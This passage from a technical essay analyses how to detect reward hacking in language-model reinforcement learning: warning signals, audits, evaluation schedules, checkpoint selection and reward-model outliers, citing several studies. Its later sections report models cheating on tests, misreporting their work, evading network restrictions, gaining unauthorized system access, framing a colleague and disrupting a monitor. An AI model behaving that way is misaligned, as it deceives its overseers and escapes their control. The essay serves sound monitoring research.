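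A simpler explanation is that the alarm detects the start of the rise. While hacks are rare, most of the variation in the measured rate is counting noise, which is unrelated from one step to the next. If the hack rate starts to climb and the subtracted trend doesn't follow it exactly, the remainder will drift and its autocorrelation will increase. The noise also limits how early this can happen. With 128 rollouts per step and a true hack rate around 1%, counting noise has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. For the autocorrelation to reach 0.7, lasting swings in the true rate would need a standard deviation of at least 1.3 points, which is more than the rate itself. The method also needs a reliable count of hacks, and a team that has one could watch it directly.

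Ecologists have found that these signals can give false alarms and miss real collapses. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the signals without any tipping point. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that populations in fairly simple models can collapse with no signal. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports that a sensitive threshold gave more than 50% false positives. A stricter threshold cut this to about 10% but detected at most 65% of real collapses.

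### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the training record alone is guaranteed to detect hacking. Their record includes every prompt, response, reward, weight and gradient, but no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts.

The proof compares two possible worlds, one where every answer the verifier accepts is correct and one where some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier, the starting weights and the random numbers are the same in both. At the first step, the training program therefore draws the same prompt, the policy writes the same answer, and the verifier gives the same reward. The update is also the same, so both worlds start the second step with identical weights and records. The same argument applies to every later step.

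An alarm calculated from the record must therefore go off in both worlds or in neither. Single runs vary with different random numbers, but the record has the same distribution in both worlds, so an alarm that goes off in 90% of the runs with hacks also goes off in 90% of the runs without them.

In the earlier example of the second-largest number, a program that returned the last number in the list passed all three tests. That program is a hack if the task is to find the second-largest number, and a correct solution if the task is to find the last one. The rewards and gradients are the same in both cases. A person can tell which it is by reading the prompt, but doing so takes knowledge of what the words ask for, which the verifier's rewards don't contain.

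Knowing that some accepted answers are hacks isn't enough to identify them from the record. Moya and colleagues take a world with both hacks and correct answers and swap the labels of all accepted answers, so that every hack becomes correct and vice versa. The record is the same in both worlds, so any guess about a particular answer is right in one and wrong in the other. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without risking correct answers.

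The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible labelling, but some monitors may still work in practice because real hacks often look suspicious to someone who understands the task. All of the more successful methods above use such outside knowledge. Beigi and colleagues chose their examples with gold tests, EleutherAI trained its second model on known exploits, and Wilhelm and colleagues trained their classifier on examples of hacking. These methods should work best on exploits similar to the ones their makers already knew.

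### What audits add

An *audit* determines whether an accepted answer is actually correct. Each audit rules out every possible world in which that answer has the other label.

Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct the training itself. From the audited answers, they estimate h, the direction in which changing the weights raises the probability of hacks fastest. They estimate the corresponding direction g for all accepted answers from the ordinary rewards. Simply moving against h could also make correct answers less likely, since both kinds of answer share the same weights. The correction therefore moves against

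h − (g·h/‖g‖²) g,

which is h without the part that points along g. For a small enough step, this leaves the total share of accepted answers unchanged. If the correction makes hacks less common, correct answers must become more common by the same amount.

The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B with a task in which the model replaces each of six digits with a pair of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mix of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers.

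| Training | Audits per run | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0 | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted answer audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The results are averages over five seeds, and the difference between 2% and 95% is far too large to be chance. The projection, which removes the part along g, mattered less. Moving directly against h reached about the same accuracy (98.4% with full audits) but took longer.

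The test favoured audits in two ways. Hacks already made up more than half of the accepted answers at the start, so even a few audits found plenty of them. The audits were also always right, because a program could check all twelve digits. When people or other models audit the answers, training on their verdicts could teach the policy to produce hacks that the auditors miss.

Audits are much less likely to catch an exploit while it is still rare. A team that checks 72 randomly chosen accepted answers has about a 95% chance of finding at least one hack if 4% of all accepted answers are hacks, but only a 7% chance if 0.1% are.

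## How often to evaluate during post-training

Even a perfect audit helps only if the sample contains the exploit and the team runs the audit before the exploit takes over. Whether both happen depends on how fast the exploit spreads, how many training steps pass between evaluations, and how many rollouts each evaluation examines. A team can choose the interval and the sample size, but it usually has to guess how fast the exploit will spread.

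### Speed, gap and sample size

Suppose the log odds of hacking rise by 0.23 per step. A hack rate of 1% then becomes 9% after 10 steps, 50% after 20 and over 99% after 50. A team that evaluates every 50 steps could measure a hack rate of 1% at one evaluation and over 99% at the next.

Some real exploits spread nearly this fast. When Bhaskar and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for writing "absolutely", the log odds of it doing so rose by about 0.16 per step during the steep part of the curve. Other exploits spread far more slowly. The rigid layout that Wang and colleagues rewarded took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, a log-odds increase of only 0.004 per step. In all their other runs with hacking, use of the rewarded feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset.

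Detecting rarer exploits requires a larger sample. If a share p of rollouts are hacks, n independent rollouts contain none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack, n must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

| Hack rate | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts needed | 29 | 59 | 149 | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

The rollouts should come from different prompts. If an exploit works on only 2% of prompts but the policy always uses it there, sampling one rollout from each of 150 prompts has a 95% chance of catching it, compared with 26% for ten rollouts from each of 15 prompts. GRPO produces many rollouts for each of a few prompts, so a large training batch can still be a small sample of prompts.

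These two calculations together give the longest safe gap. Let p be the rate that an evaluation can detect with 95% probability, and let r be the growth of the log odds per step. In the worst case, the exploit reaches p just after an evaluation. To keep the hack rate below 10% at the next one, the gap can be at most

(log(0.1/0.9) − log(p/(1 − p))) / r.

| Growth in log odds per step | Longest gap with 59 rollouts | With 299 rollouts | With 2,995 rollouts |
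|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| 0.16 | 5 steps | 15 steps | 29 steps |
| 0.05 | 15 steps | 48 steps | 94 steps |
| 0.004 | 190 steps | 600 steps | 1,200 steps |

Increasing each sample from 299 to 2,995 rollouts only doubles the allowed gap between evaluations, because the exploit grows roughly exponentially while it is rare. Halving the gap takes much less compute than making each sample ten times larger.

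The table assumes constant growth. If growth speeds up as the exploit becomes more common, as two of the three growth laws predict, a team that measures growth early will leave too long between evaluations. The table also assumes that results arrive immediately, so if training continues for 15 steps while an evaluation runs, the team will act 15 steps late.

A single hack also doesn't show that hacking is growing. If an automatic detector wrongly flags 1% of honest rollouts, a sample of 299 will contain about three flagged rollouts even if the model never hacks. Someone can read those three, but a team that relies only on the flag rate has to wait for it to change. Each evaluation needs about 1,200 rollouts for a rise from 1% to 2% to exceed two standard errors, but only about 50 for a rise from 1% to 10%.

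### Many small evaluations or a few large ones

A team that can check an average of six rollouts per training step could check six at every step or 300 every 50 steps. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one hack before the hack rate passes 10%, assuming the log odds of hacking rise by 0.23 per step and the exploit could start at any point between evaluations.

| Schedule | Chance of seeing a hack in time |
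|---|---|
| 6 rollouts every step | 94% |
| 30 rollouts every 5 steps | 92% |
| 60 rollouts every 10 steps | 85% |
| 150 rollouts every 25 steps | 58% |
| 300 rollouts every 50 steps | 35% |

The large evaluations do badly because the exploit can go from undetectable to common between two of them. If it spread ten times more slowly, all five schedules would almost certainly catch it. Small, frequent checks therefore help protect against fast exploits, and they have little downside when the exploit turns out to be slow.

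Small samples measure gold reward much less precisely. With 30 test problems and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 9 percentage points, compared with 3 points for 300 problems. A team can pool ten small evaluations to match the precision of one large one, but the result is an average over many checkpoints.

Each evaluation may also have a fixed cost, such as loading a checkpoint and setting up test environments. Let one evaluation cost as much as c training steps, and suppose that a run of T steps has a chance q of developing an exploit that the next evaluation will reveal. If evaluations are g steps apart, they cost cT/g steps in total. An exploit spreads for g/2 steps on average before the next evaluation, and the team has to discard those steps. The expected cost, cT/g + qg/2, is lowest at

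g = √(2cT/q).

For a 1,000-step run in which an exploit is certain to appear and each evaluation uses as much compute as two training steps, the best gap between evaluations is 63 steps. If the exploit has only a 10% chance of appearing, the best gap is 200 steps. An evaluation that uses a hundredth as much compute should run ten times as often.

But the formula counts only wasted computing, so it treats releasing a model that hacks as no worse than losing a few training steps. A team that cares about the released model should evaluate more often than the formula suggests.

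### Stopping after two declines

In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that a computing platform could apply to every customer's training run. The rule ends a run when the score on a held-out evaluation has fallen twice in a row, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to other jobs. It uses neither the training loss nor the reward.

The tests used simulated training jobs. In the main test, 80% of the 200 jobs were reinforcement learning from human feedback. Of these, 60% were "hacking" runs, whose scores peaked 55% to 75% of the way through and then fell. The other 40% were "healthy" runs, whose scores kept rising apart from noise.

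With an evaluation after every 15% of the run, the rule caught 99% of hacking runs (its recall) and wrongly ended 1.5% of healthy ones. Of the runs it ended, 98% were hacking runs (its precision). A rule that instead waited for the training loss to level off caught only 38% of hacking runs and ended 25% of healthy ones, because the simulated loss levelled off in both kinds of run.

The amount of computing saved depended heavily on the interval:

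| Interval between evaluations | Planned computing saved |
|---|---|
| 5% of the run | 24.1% |
| 10% | 14.8% |
| 15% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 30% | 0.7% |

The rule requires two measured declines after the peak. With a 30% interval, evaluations happen at 30%, 60% and 90% of the run. If the score peaks at 65%, it has usually fallen only once by the 90% evaluation, and the run ends before another can show a second decline. With a 5% interval, the second decline shows up about 10% of the run after the peak, so the same run can stop at around 75%.

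Some of the 24% saving probably came from incorrect stops. If hacking and healthy runs are equally large on average, ending every hacking run exactly at its peak would save only about 21% of the compute. So at the 5% interval, the rule seems to have also ended some healthy runs, or ended some hacking runs before their peak. The 98% precision is for the 15% interval.

Evaluating more often makes noise more likely to produce two declines in a row. If a healthy run's true score has levelled off and only independent noise moves the measured score, the chance of two consecutive declines is 51% over six evaluations and 97% over twenty. The simulated healthy runs were protected from this because they kept improving. Real runs often level off, so the rule could end many of them early unless it ignores small declines.

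Zhang and colleagues also varied the noise. For each noise level, the second column below gives the number of pass-or-fail questions that would have the same standard error at a pass rate of 50%.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Equivalent number of questions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 278 | 97% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 91% | 89% |
| 0.08 | 39 | 85% | 77% |
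| 0.12 | 17 | 81% | 70% |

Requiring more declines before stopping a run reduces false alarms, but each additional decline delays the stop by one evaluation interval. When the rule required one decline, it ended 127 runs, though only about 96 were hacking runs. When it required three, it ended 57, and when it required four, it ended only 2, because most runs finished before the rule could stop them.

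All of these results depend on curves that were built to decline. The researchers modelled the hacking runs on the smooth curves of Gao and colleagues, and they say the main missing evidence is tests on real training records. A sudden exploit would need a different schedule. In a 500-step run, a 15% interval leaves 75 steps between evaluations, which is more than enough for an exploit to go from 1% to over 99% at the speed in the first example. One very large drop would then be enough reason to pause the run, because waiting for a second would waste another 75 steps.

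### Steps, KL divergence and triggers

Scheduling evaluations by fraction of the run also ties the gap between them to the run's planned length, which doesn't affect how fast an exploit spreads. A gap of 5% may be safe in a short run and much too long in a run ten times the length. Scheduling by steps avoids this problem, but it doesn't adjust if the policy starts to change faster, for example because someone raised the learning rate.

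In a run without a KL penalty, evaluating after each fixed increase in KL divergence puts evaluations closer together late in the run, when a slowly growing exploit is more likely to become common. This is because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. For example, if a run reaches 20 nats at step 1,000 and the team evaluates every 2 nats, the first two evaluations come at steps 316 and 447, and the last two at steps 949 and 1,000.

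But the divergence can stop growing under a KL penalty, and then the evaluations stop too. An exploit could still spread, since going from 1% to 50% of rollouts needs only 1.6 nats of divergence, which is less than one interval in this schedule. A team that schedules by divergence should therefore also set a maximum number of steps between evaluations.

A third option is to evaluate when something unusual happens. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses this idea in a method that decides whether an agent should learn from an experience. One version checks every experience by forecasting how learning from it would change the agent's behaviour. Another runs this demanding check only if the observed reward differs from the predicted reward by more than a set amount. This trigger depends on accurate reward predictions. In a related test, an agent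 that relied on a frozen reward model did as well as one with the true reward in five of seven tasks, but its performance collapsed where the reward model contained errors.

For language models, a jump in training reward is the easiest trigger to compute, but it can come late. Suppose ordinary rollouts pass half the time and an exploit always passes. When 10% of rollouts use the exploit, the average reward is only 5 points higher on a 100-point scale. With 128 rollouts per step, the standard error of the average is 4.4 points, so the rise is hard to see at any single step. Averaging over ten steps reduces the standard error to 1.4 points, but in the fast example the exploit goes from 10% to 50% of rollouts in those ten steps. If hacks replace correct answers that already earned full reward, the average doesn't rise at all.

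A stalled task score could give an earlier warning. In experiments by Prime Intellect and by Wu and Tang, exploits spread sooner when the model had little to gain from honest work. Many healthy runs also stall, so a stall is a poor reason to end a run. It is a much better reason to run one more evaluation, because a false alarm would only add that evaluation.

A team could also shorten the gap between evaluations when a warning probe's score rises. In Beigi and colleagues' work, the score rose about 40 steps before sustained hacking. If the team has earlier runs in the same environment, it can use a simulator like Deng and colleagues' to get a cautious estimate of the step at which the hack rate will reach 50%. It has to start checking closely well before that step, because an exploit whose log odds rise by 0.05 per step takes about 90 steps to go from 1% to 50%.

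These triggers work only if the exploit changes something the team records, so they can add evaluations to a fixed schedule but can't safely replace it.

### Combining cheap and expensive checks

Training already generates rollouts at every step, so a simple script can search them for known tricks, such as edited test files or early exits, with almost no extra time or compute. Running held-out tests on a checkpoint takes more compute, and having experts read rollouts takes even longer. By the square-root formula above, each check should have its own interval, from every step for the script to perhaps every few hundred steps for the experts.

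Quick automated checks can also be used to select rollouts for slower checks, such as expert review. Suppose hacks make up 0.1% of rollouts, and a script flags 2% of all rollouts, including 80% of the hacks. Hacks then make up 4% of the flagged rollouts. An expert needs to read only 74 flagged rollouts for a 95% chance of finding at least one hack, compared with 2,995 randomly chosen rollouts. The script has to search about 3,700 rollouts to flag 74, but this takes much less effort than expert review.

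Anthropic used a two-stage search of this kind after several Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests. The first scan searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for signs of internet access. It flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar severity.

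Filtering can also miss incidents. A much narrower scan before that search, covering about 141,000 transcripts, left out a set in which the models also had internet access, and one of the four incidents was in that set. A team should therefore also review some randomly chosen rollouts that the initial check didn't flag.

Some exploits are hard to recognize in a single rollout, even when it is read carefully. Wang and colleagues tested two monitors that judged the rollouts from each step separately, and both missed the hacking in three of six runs. For example, an answer with a warm closing remark looks normal unless the reader knows that early checkpoints rarely wrote such remarks and later ones write them almost every time.

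The researchers therefore built an agent that compares early and late rollouts, guesses what the model is exploiting, and narrows down when it began. The agent couldn't see the clean reward or the planted bonus. The better of two versions found the hacking in all six runs and missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average. General coding agents also found the hacking each time but dated it less reliably, and one placed an onset 302 steps too early. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run.

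Such a search is possible only if the team has saved the rollouts. If the hack rate rises steadily, repeatedly halving the interval finds the step to return to among 500 in about nine checks. Saving rollouts at every step and examining them closely only after an alarm therefore takes much less work than examining every step closely. The team can use the saved rollouts to decide how far back to go, though saving them doesn't make the first alarm come any earlier.

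### What Anthropic discloses about its own runs

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that automatic classifiers checked for cheating in episodes sampled at every step of reinforcement learning. The company also tested the model "continuously throughout the post-training process" and reports some results for earlier checkpoints. It doesn't give the interval between tests in steps, hours or compute, so outsiders can't work out how far an exploit could have spread between two full tests.

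The classifiers found far less successful hacking than researchers usually see in experiments with planted loopholes. In a large group of coding environments, about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes earned reward by cheating, which here meant getting answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. Earlier Claude models had rates between 0.12% and 0.44%. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on the system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, gives rates for a different trick, in which the model got around network restrictions to download useful data.

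| Behaviour in training | Share of episodes | Sample for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| False report of its own work (Mythos 5.1) | 0.18% | About 1,700 |
| Rewarded cheating in coding (Mythos 5.1) | 0.06% | About 5,000 |
| Attempt to get around network restrictions (Mythos Preview) | 0.05% | About 6,000 |
| Successful attempt (Mythos Preview) | 0.01% | About 30,000 |

At these rates, an evaluation with a few hundred rollouts would usually find nothing. According to the notes, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand Mythos Preview transcripts, enough to contain dozens of the successful attempts. *Section 4b* of the same notes also describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts and looked for internal features linked to reward hacking and deception.

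Tests of partly trained checkpoints may use smaller samples. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the model's system card on a check for deliberate underperformance that used 1,000 transcripts from four versions of the model: two partly trained checkpoints, the final model, and a version trained only to be helpful. If each version supplied 250 transcripts, the behaviour had to occur in at least 1.2% of a version's transcripts for the check to have a 95% chance of catching it in that version.

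A low average can also hide a serious problem in a few environments. Early in the Mythos 5.1 run, people reading rollouts noticed that some computer-use tasks rewarded destructive behaviour. For example, a task might show a login screen without giving the model a password, which encouraged it to guess one. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments and found that about half either rewarded hacking or left an obvious way to do it. If 5,000 sampled episodes are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, each environment supplies only five. An exploit that occurs in 20% of an environment's episodes would then have a one-in-three chance of not appearing in the sample.

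The company had tested these environments before training, but it had used older models that couldn't find some of the hacks, and it had not rechecked old environments after improving its tests. It has since found that weaker models discover more of the hacks when given much more computing time and better prompts. This kind of test only has to run once per environment, so it can use far more compute than any test a team could run at every step.

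Anthropic's August 2026 post on its alignment and security work shows how the time between an alarm and a decision adds to the delay. By spring 2026, the company was producing new training environments faster than it could check them. A person had to decide on each environment that the automatic review flagged, and Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. The three days of the Mythos Preview run that it discarded reflected the whole delay, from the first bad habits to the decision to go back. The post gives that delay in days, not training steps, so it can't be compared with the gaps calculated above.

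The company publishes its risk reports much less often, every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). These reports assess the dangers of its models and don't set a schedule for tests during training, when an exploit can take over within hours or days.

More frequent tests also don't help if none of them covers the relevant behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the security incidents. It had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no solution within the permitted targets.

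## Which checkpoint to keep

When a training run ends or an alarm stops it, the team has to decide which saved checkpoint to release or continue from. The choice usually matters little in a healthy run, but if the model increasingly exploits flaws in the reward as training goes on, the wrong selection rule can leave the team with a model that cheats on nearly every task.

### Five rules on one run

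A hypothetical coding run saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. One exploit passes every training test and fails every held-out test, and the odds that the model uses it grow about sixfold with each checkpoint. The model also slowly gets better at solving problems without the exploit. The team scores each checkpoint on 500 held-out problems, which gives a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points. The true pass rate is what the team would measure with unlimited problems. For simplicity, this example assumes the team knows the hack rate exactly.

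| Step | Training pass rate | Held-out score | True pass rate | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 31% | 30% | 0% |
| 100 | 36% | 35% | 36% | 0% |
| 150 | 41% | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| 200 | 45% | 44% | 45% | 0.02% |
| 250 | 48% | 50% | 48% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 0.7% |
| 350 | 54% | 52% | 50% | 4% |
| 400 | 62% | 43% | 42% | 20% |
| 450 | 82% | 21% | 22% | 60% |
| 500 | 95% | 6% | 5% | 90% |

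With onset defined as a hack rate of 2%, five common rules give these results:

| Rule | Step kept | True pass rate | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 500 | 5% | 90% |
| Highest training reward | 500 | 5% | 90% |
| Best held-out score | 350 | 50% | 4% |
| Last checkpoint before onset | 300 | 50% | 0.7% |
| One checkpoint earlier, as a safety margin | 250 | 48% | 0.1% |

The first two rules agree whenever an exploit is still spreading at the end of a run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a real run in which training reward was misleading. A four-billion-parameter model learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It earned points for correct answers, and separate points for searching well and backing up its answers. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly right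 answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score works far better, but in the invented run that checkpoint already hacks in 4% of rollouts. The model was still getting better at solving problems honestly, which made up for the problems it lost to hacking. The true pass rate is the same at steps 300 and 350, and the four-point gap between their scores is noise.

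Keeping the last checkpoint before onset avoids this, but which checkpoint that is depends on the threshold for onset. A 10% threshold would keep step 350, and a 25% threshold would keep step 400, which has a true pass rate of 42%. The rule can also keep a checkpoint from after performance has peaked. In the coding run by Beigi and colleagues, the gold score peaked about 60 steps before sustained hacking began.

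In the invented run, the safety margin lowers the pass rate by two points and makes hacks about six times rarer. While an exploit is rare and its log odds grow by r per step, going back 2.3/r steps makes it ten times rarer, which is 64 steps here. For an exploit that grows as slowly as Wang and colleagues' rigid layout, it would take almost 600 steps, and the team would lose much more of the useful training.

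Combining these rules works better than using any one of them alone. The team first rules out every checkpoint whose hack rate is above a set limit. Among the rest, it keeps the earliest one whose held-out score is within one standard error of the best. In the invented run, this gives step 250. When scores are practically tied, the earlier checkpoint is better because it has had less time to learn exploits that the team hasn't found.

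### Why the best score looks too good

If a team keeps the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints, it keeps the one whose score was raised most by luck. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The table shows how much this inflates the top score when the pass rate is near 50%.

| Checkpoints compared | 36 questions | 100 questions | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
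|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 points | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 12.8 points | 7.7 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 18.7 points | 11.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

These figures assume that the checkpoints' errors are independent of one another. But all checkpoints usually answer the same questions, so an easy set raises all their scores by a similar amount. If the errors of each pair of checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1−ρ), so it halves when ρ is 0.75.

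Verma ran into this problem when first choosing among checkpoints with about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. With 500 questions each, its scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%, and some nearby checkpoints changed places in the ranking. Because the first test used so few questions, selection noise alone could explain the drops of about 11 and 7 points.

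A large test doesn't remove every error. Verma evaluated the same model twice with 500 questions per dataset, and its average across datasets fell from 30.8% to about 23.1%. That gap is too big to be sampling error, so something about the measurement must have changed. Possible causes include a different question file and a different way of extracting answers, but Verma doesn't identify the cause.

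Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing checkpoints, since the 95% margin of error on one score is then 4.4 points. But the margin on the difference between two independent scores is 6.2 points, so a team could still miss a real gap of five points. Comparing the checkpoints question by question on the same 500 questions reduces that margin to 3.4 points if they differ on 15% of the questions.

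Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured selection noise in 75 training runs, most of them on mathematics. They split the test questions into two halves, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34), so almost all of the apparent gain was noise.

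When the researchers chose checkpoints using about 300 separate validation questions instead of 32, accuracy on new questions rose by 0.3 points, but the chosen checkpoints were still not clearly better than the last ones. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, as many teams do, gave results 0.7 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

These models learned by imitating worked examples and had no reward to exploit, so the last checkpoint was a safe choice. Under reinforcement learning, the last checkpoint can be 45 points worse than the best, as in the invented run. A few hundred held-out questions can easily separate scores of 5% and 50%, but not 48% and 50%, so held-out tests are much more useful for rejecting bad checkpoints than for ranking good ones.

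### How a test turns into a proxy

Every time a team uses a test to choose a model, it optimizes a little against that test. A team that tries 20 recipes, saves ten checkpoints from each and keeps the best of the 200 has done best-of-200 sampling over models, even though no model trained on the test. On a 500-question test, luck alone would inflate the winning score by about six points if the errors were independent.

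A bigger test reduces the effect of luck but doesn't fix flaws in the test itself. If the held-out tests for a coding model never use large inputs, programs that are far too slow for real use lose no points. A team that keeps choosing the top-scoring checkpoint could gradually select for checkpoints that write such programs, and adding another thousand questions with only small inputs wouldn't reveal the problem.

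Sometimes the test used to select a checkpoint has the same flaws as the reward. *PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, selects checkpoints using generated questions that aren't in the training data, but it scores the answers with the same judge that provides the training reward. The new questions protect against memorization, but they wouldn't protect against a model that had learned to exploit the judge. The final benchmarks are separate from this test.

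Teams need a final test that played no part in any earlier choice. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), the researchers compared checkpoints on 150 development items, chose the one from step 100, and only then ran the final test of 945 items. Because they had already chosen, selection noise couldn't inflate the final score.

The final test works only once. If the result is disappointing and the team goes back for another checkpoint, the test becomes a selection test too. Setting a pass mark in advance doesn't fully solve this. A checkpoint whose true score is one standard error below the mark has a 16% chance of passing. If the team tries ten such checkpoints with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 82%.

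### Choosing from training logs

Held-out tests take compute, and for some tasks no good test exists. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, propose a rule that needs only the training logs:

1. Take all the questions from the 100 training steps before a checkpoint.
2. For each question, measure the model's uncertainty, which is the average negative log probability per token across its eight answers.
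3. Keep the few percent of questions with the highest uncertainty.
4. Average the reward that the model earned on those questions.

The team keeps the checkpoint with the highest average. It reasons that late checkpoints all do well on easy questions, so scores on hard questions are more useful for picking the best one.

The researchers trained three models with up to about a billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems, and tested them on four others. This gave 12 combinations of model and test for each training set. The new rule had the best result, or tied for it, in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 combinations for the three training sets. It did so more often than choosing the last checkpoint, the one with the highest training reward, or the one with the highest reward on separate validation questions.

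The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new rule, because the researchers chose the percentage in step 3 by trying different values on one of the four tests. Another test has at most 50 questions, so a gain of 2.5 to 5 points there means only one to three more right answers. The researchers also ran all four tests on the same chosen checkpoints, so the 36 results are less independent than they seem.

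These experiments had no known loophole either, so they tested whether the rule selects the best of several checkpoints that don't hack, not whether it avoids one that does. Moya and colleagues proved that the logs can be the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, in which case the rule has to choose the same checkpoint either way.

Focusing on hard questions could even make the choice worse. If one checkpoint honestly solves 20% of the most uncertain questions, while a later one solves 10% and hacks another 60%, the rule scores them 0.2 and 0.7 and keeps the later one. Hacks are often most common on questions that the model can't solve, so average training reward over all questions might mislead less. But a model could also write a memorized exploit with great confidence, and then the questions it hacks would drop out of the uncertain group and the hacks wouldn't affect the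 score.

So the rule is promising for tasks where the reward is accurate, such as math problems with known answers. For other tasks, a team could use it to rank checkpoints that have passed a separate check for hacking.

### Outliers inside a reward model

A learned reward model's internal representation of each answer is another possible signal. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model that compresses an answer into a list of numbers and calculates the score from that list. During training, it learns to keep information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest.

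The researchers compared answers from before and after reinforcement learning, using four language models and 15 datasets. They asked GPT-4 to identify the hacked answers, and these consistently lay far from the answers that the model gave before reinforcement learning. The researchers measure this with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the list of numbers for one answer, μ is the average list for the earlier answers, and Σ is their covariance matrix. With only one number per answer, d would be the number of standard deviations from the average. With more, the covariance matrix also accounts for numbers that tend to rise and fall together.

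If the earlier answers follow a normal distribution, d² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the chance that an ordinary answer would lie at least that far out. Miao and colleagues flag an answer when this chance is below a threshold such as 1%. They suggest tracking the share of flagged answers during training and using it to decide when to stop.

This could give a fairly early warning. About 1% of ordinary answers exceed the threshold by design, and with 300 answers the standard error of that share is 0.6 percentage points. If every hacked answer were an outlier, the rise would be clear once about 2% of answers were hacks. Some harmless changes that increase the KL divergence also shouldn't affect the signal. For example, if people don't care whether an answer opens with a greeting, InfoRM should discard that information, and a new greeting wouldn't count as a deviation.

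Looking for outliers in the reward model's internal representations could flag real improvements, because reinforcement learning is supposed to produce answers that the original model rarely gave. It can also miss hacks if the reward model can't distinguish a convincing false claim from a true one, since the two will have similar representations and neither will be an outlier. The method also doesn't work when the reward comes only from unit tests, which have no internal representations.

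### What a checkpoint from after onset may carry

A late checkpoint may behave badly on other tasks as well as perform worse on the one it was trained for. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that once their model learned to hack coding tasks, its misaligned behaviour rose on unrelated tests, including tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious people.

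The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models and found lower and less consistent rates. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the models in four runs learned to hack after training on documents about hacks. Their overall misalignment scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from one test, in which the models framed a colleague in 15% to 65% of cases.

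Two of the institute's four models became significantly more misaligned after training on the documents alone, without any reinforcement learning. In another setting, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack, but its misalignment score fell.

Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B showed essentially no broader misalignment after reinforcement learning without such documents. Their hacking carried over to some new coding tasks, but they scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitoring system, which it had also done before training.

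| | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic's own | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes of each | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B |
| How the model learned about the hacks | Documents or prompts | Documents, prompts or both | By trying things during training |
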